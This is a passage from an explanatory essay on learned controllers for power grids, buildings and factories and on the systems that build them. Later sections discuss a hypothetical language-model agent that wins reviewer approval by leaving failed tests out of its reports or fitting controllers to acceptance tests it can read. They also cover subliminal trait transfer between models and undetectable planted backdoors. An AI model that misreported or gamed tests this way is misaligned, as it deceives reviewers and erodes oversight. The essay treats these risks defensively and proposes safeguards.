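The swings shrink as long as $\alpha(1+NkX)$ is below 2. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the limit rises from a million inverters to about 5.7 million, and the resting point stays the same. In Zhu and Liu's simulation, the network that had swung between two states settled after this change. But smaller values of $\alpha$ make the inverters slower to respond to a passing cloud.

Lowering the gain $k$ also stabilizes the voltage but leaves more of the error uncorrected. At half the critical number of inverters, two-thirds of the original disturbance remains. A manufacturer has to choose $k$ without knowing how many inverters a customer's neighbours will install over the next ten years.

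Inverters could instead adjust their own gains. In a simulation in *Lyapunov Stability of Smart Inverters Using Linearized DistFlow Approximation* (2020), each inverter monitored its own voltage for flicker and lowered its gain when it detected any. In one test, a single inverter lowering its gain was enough to damp the oscillation.

In *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, Dong and Cui (2026) let each inverter learn its own gain. Their inverters add each new correction to the last one, which multiplies the error by $1-NkX$ at each step, so the error eventually disappears if $NkX$ is below 2. An inverter would normally need readings from the whole network to work out whether a higher gain would help everyone, but Dong and Cui prove that its own voltage readings are enough in a standard simplified model of a power line. The proof relies on any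 two inverters affecting each other's voltage equally.

Many controllers can learn at once and still be reliable if the coupling between them has a known structure. But each gain has to stay within fixed bounds that preserve a margin of stability, and choosing those bounds requires some knowledge of the whole network. The same is true of the neural network controllers in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which are built to satisfy a stability condition regardless of their training data. The condition becomes less restrictive when the controllers can share measurements.

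Joint simulation can reveal problems that tests of single devices miss. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of simulated grids with 14 to 118 substations, developed with grid operators, in which a learned controller has to keep the grid running for a month in five-minute steps. Standard learning methods performed poorly, but did far better with a few of the operators' own rules, such as leaving a healthy grid alone. Because a single controller runs the whole grid, these tasks don't show how thousands of separate learners would interact. Any simulation also depends on a good inventory of what is connected, and Spain's grid operators had little information about rooftop solar.

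The most direct remedy is to set limits for the whole system. An operator can cap how fast a fleet's total demand changes, or calculate settings for each location. In *Network-Cognizant Voltage Droop Control for Distribution Grids* (2017), a central program recalculated the gains of 21 inverters every 15 minutes. In a test, these gains kept the voltage within limits, while settings from an industry guideline let it rise too high. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) describes a method with less central control, in which learned battery controllers exchange a small amount of information so that they don't all charge or discharge at once.

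Central limits depend on communication, and whoever sets them can make many devices fail at once. Under Britain's draft rules, for example, a company that controls appliances remotely could change their random delays. If it set the delay to zero by mistake, a million chargers would start together again. A safer design would keep a minimum delay in the device, where a remote command can't remove it.

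These engineering limits would not stop a few large battery operators from holding back trades, because trading less breaks no limit on voltage or demand. A regulator would have to limit how much storage one company controls, or check whether batteries sit idle when trading would be profitable. Abada and Lambin found that a regulator could also improve results by intervening while the programs learn. That would require access to the companies' training systems as well as their bids.

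## The systems that design, train and update the controllers

A battery program that holds back trades learned to do so in training, before anyone installed it. The camera, the bearing model and the valve controller also get their behaviour from earlier decisions. Engineers used to make most of these decisions, but language models now make some of them.

### From a specification to an update

Most learned controllers go through roughly these steps:

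| Step | Decision | Who or what usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the device should do and what it must never do | The customer and engineers |
| Data | Which records to use and what the labels mean | Engineers and operators, sometimes with a large model that labels examples |
| Reward or loss | How to score behaviour | Engineers, or a language model |
| Training | Which network design to use and which version to keep | Engineers, search software or a language model |
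| Compression | How much accuracy to give up for a smaller model | Engineers, within limits set by the chip |
| Signing | Whether this exact file may run on the devices | A person with authority to release it, or an automatic test |
| Updates | When to retrain and when to replace the old version | A schedule and an automatic score |

The last steps can run without a person. At the hotel, the second version of the valve controller that Ali and colleagues describe starts training at 2 am. It makes up to 10,000 adjustments using records from that day and earlier. An evaluator then scores the result on records from Sundays that were left out of the training data. If the newly trained version is promoted, its file replaces the old one between two control decisions. Every cooling unit in the building uses the same weights, so a bad version would reach all of them at once, but the controller still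 runs only in shadow mode.

Training penalizes the new version for acting differently from the current one, which limits the damage a single night's update can do. But if the preferred valve opening moved by one percentage point a night, it could be 30 points away after a month. The evaluator also measures how far the new version has moved from the building's original controls, which should reveal such a drift. It would be less likely to catch a fault that appears only on busy weekdays, because it tests on Sundays.

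### Language models that write the reward

*MLREF* (2026) prompts a language model to act as a reward engineer. The model reads a description of the task and writes a reward function as code, using variables from the simulator.

The reward still has to be evaluated. Eureka, an earlier system from Nvidia, judges rewards by a success metric that people define in advance. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes a system that doesn't require one. A language model writes several candidate rewards from a written description of the machine and the goal, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains a controller on each. Language models then generate performance metrics from the same description, and the system uses these metrics to rank the controllers and improve the best rewards.

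The results were comparable to Eureka's or better, but the average candidate failed, so the researchers had to run the process several times. If one candidate in ten works, 20 candidates have an 88% chance of including at least one that works. The system then has to select a working candidate, so the outcome depends more on the metrics.

Suppose the description asks for a room at 22 degrees, and the language model measures success by the average temperature. A room that spends half the day at 19 degrees and half at 25 gets a perfect score. If the model also wrote the reward from the same misunderstanding, the reward and the metric will agree, so no discrepancy will reveal the mistake. An engineer who chose the metric separately might have avoided it.

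### Language models that design networks and write control code

*AutoMCU* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to design networks for microcontrollers. One agent proposes a design, and the chip maker's own software checks whether it fits in memory. If it fits, another agent trains it briefly and reports its accuracy. The first agent uses the results to propose a better design, and the process repeats until a design meets the user's requirements or the system runs out of attempts.

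On a standard set of small colour photographs, the resulting networks averaged 89.3% accuracy with working memory and storage each limited to one megabyte. Each search took about 1.6 hours of computing and cost 45 cents. An older search method reached 89.8%, but took 257 hours, cost $53 and exceeded both limits.

The memory check is strong because separate software performs it, and the result doesn't depend on what the language model expects. The accuracy check is weaker because the system records each design's accuracy and memory use, and a camera that finds cracks would be indistinguishable by either number from one that relies on the lamp.

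*When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025) describes a similar system that calls a language model at every step, from preparing the data to writing the code that runs on the device.

Language models also write conventional control code. In *Spec2Control*, Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) describe a system that turns written plant requirements into diagrams of control logic. Their employer, the engineering company ABB, is building the system into its commercial tools. On 65 test cases, the system got 98.6% of the connections in its control strategies right and could save an estimated 94% to 96% of the labour.

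One example is a fertilizer reactor whose diagram has 32 connections. If each connection had an independent 1.4% chance of being wrong, about 36% of such diagrams would contain at least one error. The error could be in the connection that stops acid from flowing into an overfull reactor. A control engineer supervises the process and can correct the diagram, but the task used to take an hour or two and is now estimated to take two to seven minutes. Engineers probably used some of the lost time to notice when the requirements themselves didn't make sense.

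### Code and tests with the same mistake

Code can look correct and still fail when it runs a machine. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected AI-written control programs to simulated factory equipment. In one example, a program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is a little slow, the lift goes up and leaves the part behind. The commands are in the right order, but the program never checks that the gripper is holding anything.

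GPT-5.5 completed about 84% of cases that involved a single function or job, but only 24.5% of cases in which independent jobs had to share equipment. Of all the cases in which its program passed a basic check of format and connections, 37% still ended in failure or broke a safety rule. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better.

The researchers also tested four systems that check the code before submitting it, but found no consistent improvement. In one case, a system wrote both a program and the properties it had to satisfy. The program waited for confirmation that a part had arrived before letting go of it, but the part could arrive only after the program let go, so the program waited forever. It passed its checks because they contained the same misunderstanding. The simulated factory exposed the mistake because it did not depend on the language model's interpretation of the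 sensor.

### Drexler's account of AI as services

An AI that can design controllers for hotels, factories and vehicles sounds much more general than any of the controllers. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that even very advanced AI of this sort could be a collection of services, each with a limited task, rather than a single agent with its own long-term goals.

In one of Drexler's examples, a translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of law, chemistry and psychology, but its job is still to turn one text into another. Broad knowledge therefore does not require broad goals. Developing AI does not require them either, since it consists of tasks such as interpreting a request, suggesting a design, testing it and monitoring the result. If AI systems can do each of these tasks, together they can produce new services and improve their own technology, although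 no single system rewrites itself.

Drexler also stresses that developing a system is separate from using it. A finished product does not need to contain the tools that made it, so engineers can test a stable version before release. Embedded controllers fit this description unusually well. A frozen bearing model cannot redesign itself, and the hotel's valve network doesn't set its own reward, even though a separate program retrains it every night.

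Drexler concludes that people would gain little from building a powerful self-modifying agent, since AI services could do the same work. He also accepts that these services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and that more research is needed on how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging.

### Objections to the services account

One objection is that services can combine to form an agent. If a planner, a programmer and a tester are connected, share a memory and repeat their cycle until a hotel's energy bill falls, the combination pursues a goal over many steps, even if none of its parts does. Dai and colleagues' system already has much of this structure, although its task is narrow and it stops after a set number of attempts.

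Another objection is that the development service itself starts to resemble the agent that Drexler hoped to avoid. To design a good hotel controller, it has to know that guests dislike humidity, that staff override noisy valves and that managers judge results by the energy meter. It may also need to pursue a goal for months, because some faults appear only in summer.

Drexler answers that design can remain a series of limited tasks. The service proposes a controller, predicts its costs and risks, then stops so that people can decide what to do. This is possible, but it depends on companies choosing to keep stopping for that decision. In 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems which choose their own actions will outperform those that only advise, so competition will favour them. Drexler expects this pressure to be strong for fast tactical decisions and much weaker for strategic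 ones, where people have time to evaluate advice. Controller updates are somewhere in between, since a week's delay usually does little harm, but reviewing thousands of updates takes a lot of work.

In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler judged that the services account still fitted reality quite well. However, it had anticipated specialized systems, whereas language models provide many services with one general technology. Drexler also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than the 2019 report suggested, and that people would probably build them despite the risks. Language models could readily act out the worst kinds of agent if prompted. Drexler still favours limited roles, and sees people who misuse AI as the most likely main threat.

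Drexler's account describes embedded controllers well, but it fits only some of the systems that make them. A language model that writes one reward function and stops is a service, while one that runs experiments for weeks, keeps a record of what the reviewers rejected and can release its own updates is much closer to an agent.

### Why deception matters again

A network that controls a valve can't deceive anyone because it doesn't represent people or make plans. A language-model agent that designs these networks may do both, so it could deceive people through the reports it writes or the software it runs.

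Suppose a company trains such an agent by rewarding it whenever reviewers approve an update. The agent can earn approval by producing good controllers, but also by leaving failed tests out of its report. If it can read the acceptance tests, it could also produce a controller that does well only on those tests. The agent would be the one deceiving the reviewers, so the controller would need no concept of a test or a reviewer.

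Power-seeking becomes more plausible too, because an agent that manages updates may hold passwords, control computing resources and be able to change the tests.

The failures that Kim and colleagues found look like ordinary mistakes, but a mistake can do just as much harm. If a language model puts a wrong setting in a shared reward, every device in the fleet gets a controller trained on that reward. Errors spread more slowly when control code is written separately for each plant, although the same language model may make the same mistake at one plant after another.

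Reviewers also need to see how an agent reached its result. To save computing and keep the agents focused, Dai and colleagues designed their system so that each agent passes on only a short summary of its work. If a system releases updates, the company should also store the full record of the agents' work where the agents can't edit it.

### What a small model inherits from a large one

Engineers often train a small model, called the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. If the teacher mistakes scratches for cracks, the student will probably learn to do the same, because the mistake is in the labels it trains on.

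In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a teacher language model a preference for a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any explicit reference to the animal, then trained a student model on the numbers. The student acquired the preference. Harmful tendencies could also pass through numbers. The transfer worked when teacher and student shared a starting model, and generally failed when they didn't.

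*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a language model of seven billion parameters. The model named the cat as its favourite animal 3.1% of the time before training, 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats, and 2.9% after training on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

They also tested a small image network, which is closer to an embedded camera. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits, and it had some extra outputs that nobody had trained. The student learned to copy those extra outputs on random noise, without seeing a digit or a label. It then recognized 75% of digits correctly if it had started from the same initial parameters as the teacher, but 9.5%, about chance, if it had started from different ones.

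The mathematics explains why the starting point matters. Let $\Delta_T$ be the change that training made to the teacher's parameters, and let $J$ describe how the extra outputs respond to small parameter changes. If the student starts where the teacher did, its error on those outputs is roughly $J\Delta_T$. A small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared error then changes the student's parameters by

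$$\Delta_S\approx\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T\approx\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it. In doing so, it also picks up whatever else the teacher learned, including how to recognize digits. If the student starts from a different point than the teacher, its error also includes the difference between their starting points, which is unrelated to digits and can outweigh the rest of the error.

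Two later papers disagree about how strict the condition is for language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two different models. For example, numbers from a teacher that preferred cats raised the other model's rate of preferring cats only from 1.5% to 1.7%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer between different models, after trying many training settings. A student passed its test if it ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student. With a shared model, 97% of students passed, and the typical gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. With different starting parameters and a different order of training data, 19% passed, and the typical gain was 0.8 points. The effect therefore exists without a shared start, but it is usually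 much weaker when transmitted through generated numbers.

The transfer was not consistently weaker when the student learned directly from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, a common way to train small language models. But these included probabilities for animal names, and removing those names sharply reduced the transfer in the tests where this was done.

The original condition was that teacher and student start from the same parameters. Most small vision and control networks can't meet it if their teacher is a large language model, because their structure is different. A network that monitors bearings using vibration readings also has no output that could express a preference for cats, but it could still learn the teacher's mistakes about bearings.

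The condition can hold between two smaller models. A company might build both the teacher and the student camera from the same public image network, or train each year's controller from the previous one. A language model inside a device might also start from the same model as its teacher. Checking the training data for anything suspicious may then not be enough. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that much of the transfer between language models depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different words, and that excluding those positions mostly removes it. Starting the student from different parameters is simpler if the company can afford to train it again.

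### Planted behaviour

An attacker, a dishonest employee or a compromised AI agent could also plant unwanted behaviour in a model, which would work normally until it received a particular input.

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can plant a response that no practical test of its outputs will reveal. For some kinds of network, even inspecting the parameters doesn't reveal it. If one input in a trillion produces the response, for example, a million random tests have only a one in a million chance of finding it.

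The proof does not show that planted behaviour is common, and it is unclear how far it applies to a network as small as the hotel's forecaster. It also concerns whether planted behaviour can be detected, not how much harm it can do. A rate limit in ordinary code still applies to a valve controller with planted behaviour, and engineers can prove that the limit holds without finding that behaviour.

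### Protecting the update chain

Signing an update protects the file on its way to the device. The company uses a secret key to sign that exact file, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone changes the file, the check fails. Oesch and colleagues recommend combining signing with rollback prevention, which stops an attacker from installing an old version with a known flaw. The company may still need to restore an old version after a bad release, so it should be able to re-sign it under a new version number.

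A device can also use attestation to prove to the company's server that it is running approved software, before it receives a new model or the key to decrypt it.

None of this shows that the approved model is safe. Oesch and colleagues note that an approved file may itself be malicious. In 2019, attackers got into the systems of the software company SolarWinds, including the one it used to build its products. In 2020, the company distributed an update that had a valid signature but contained the attackers' code, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

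Because the hotel controller learns on the device, its parameters can change every night, and a signature on yesterday's file won't match today's. Oesch and colleagues discuss a similar problem with devices that rearrange their parameters for security, and suggest approving the original model and the code that changes it. A company could likewise sign the controller's starting model, the training program and its limits.

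Records of origin list the data, reward, starting model, software and approvals behind each version. They help a company find everything a mistake affected, though they don't prevent the mistake. If someone discovers that a public image network contains planted behaviour, a company with good records can identify within minutes every camera built from that network.

Independent retraining is a stronger check. A second team trains its own model from the recorded data, with different starting parameters and different tools, and compares the results. This is cheap for small models. At the 45 cents per search that Dai and colleagues report, ten new networks would cost less than $5. If the original and retrained camera models disagree on 1% of 100,000 photographs, people have 1,000 to examine. The comparison could still miss a planted response to a rare input, but the company could install the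 retrained model instead. The comparison would also miss errors in the data or specification that both models share.

The company should also separate proposing changes from approving them. The language model that writes a controller should not be the only source of its tests, hold the signing key or control the records that reviewers see. A second language model can help check the work, but it may make the same errors as the first, so at least one check should come from a simulator, a meter or a person who worked from the original requirements.

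People can't approve every new controller. If a company has 1,000 buildings that each produce a new controller every night, and each review takes ten minutes, the company would need about 21 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. It would be more practical for people to approve the reward, the data rules, the tests and the limits on how far a controller may change, and let ordinary software apply them each night. Any change to those rules would need a person's approval, whether an engineer or an AI proposed it.
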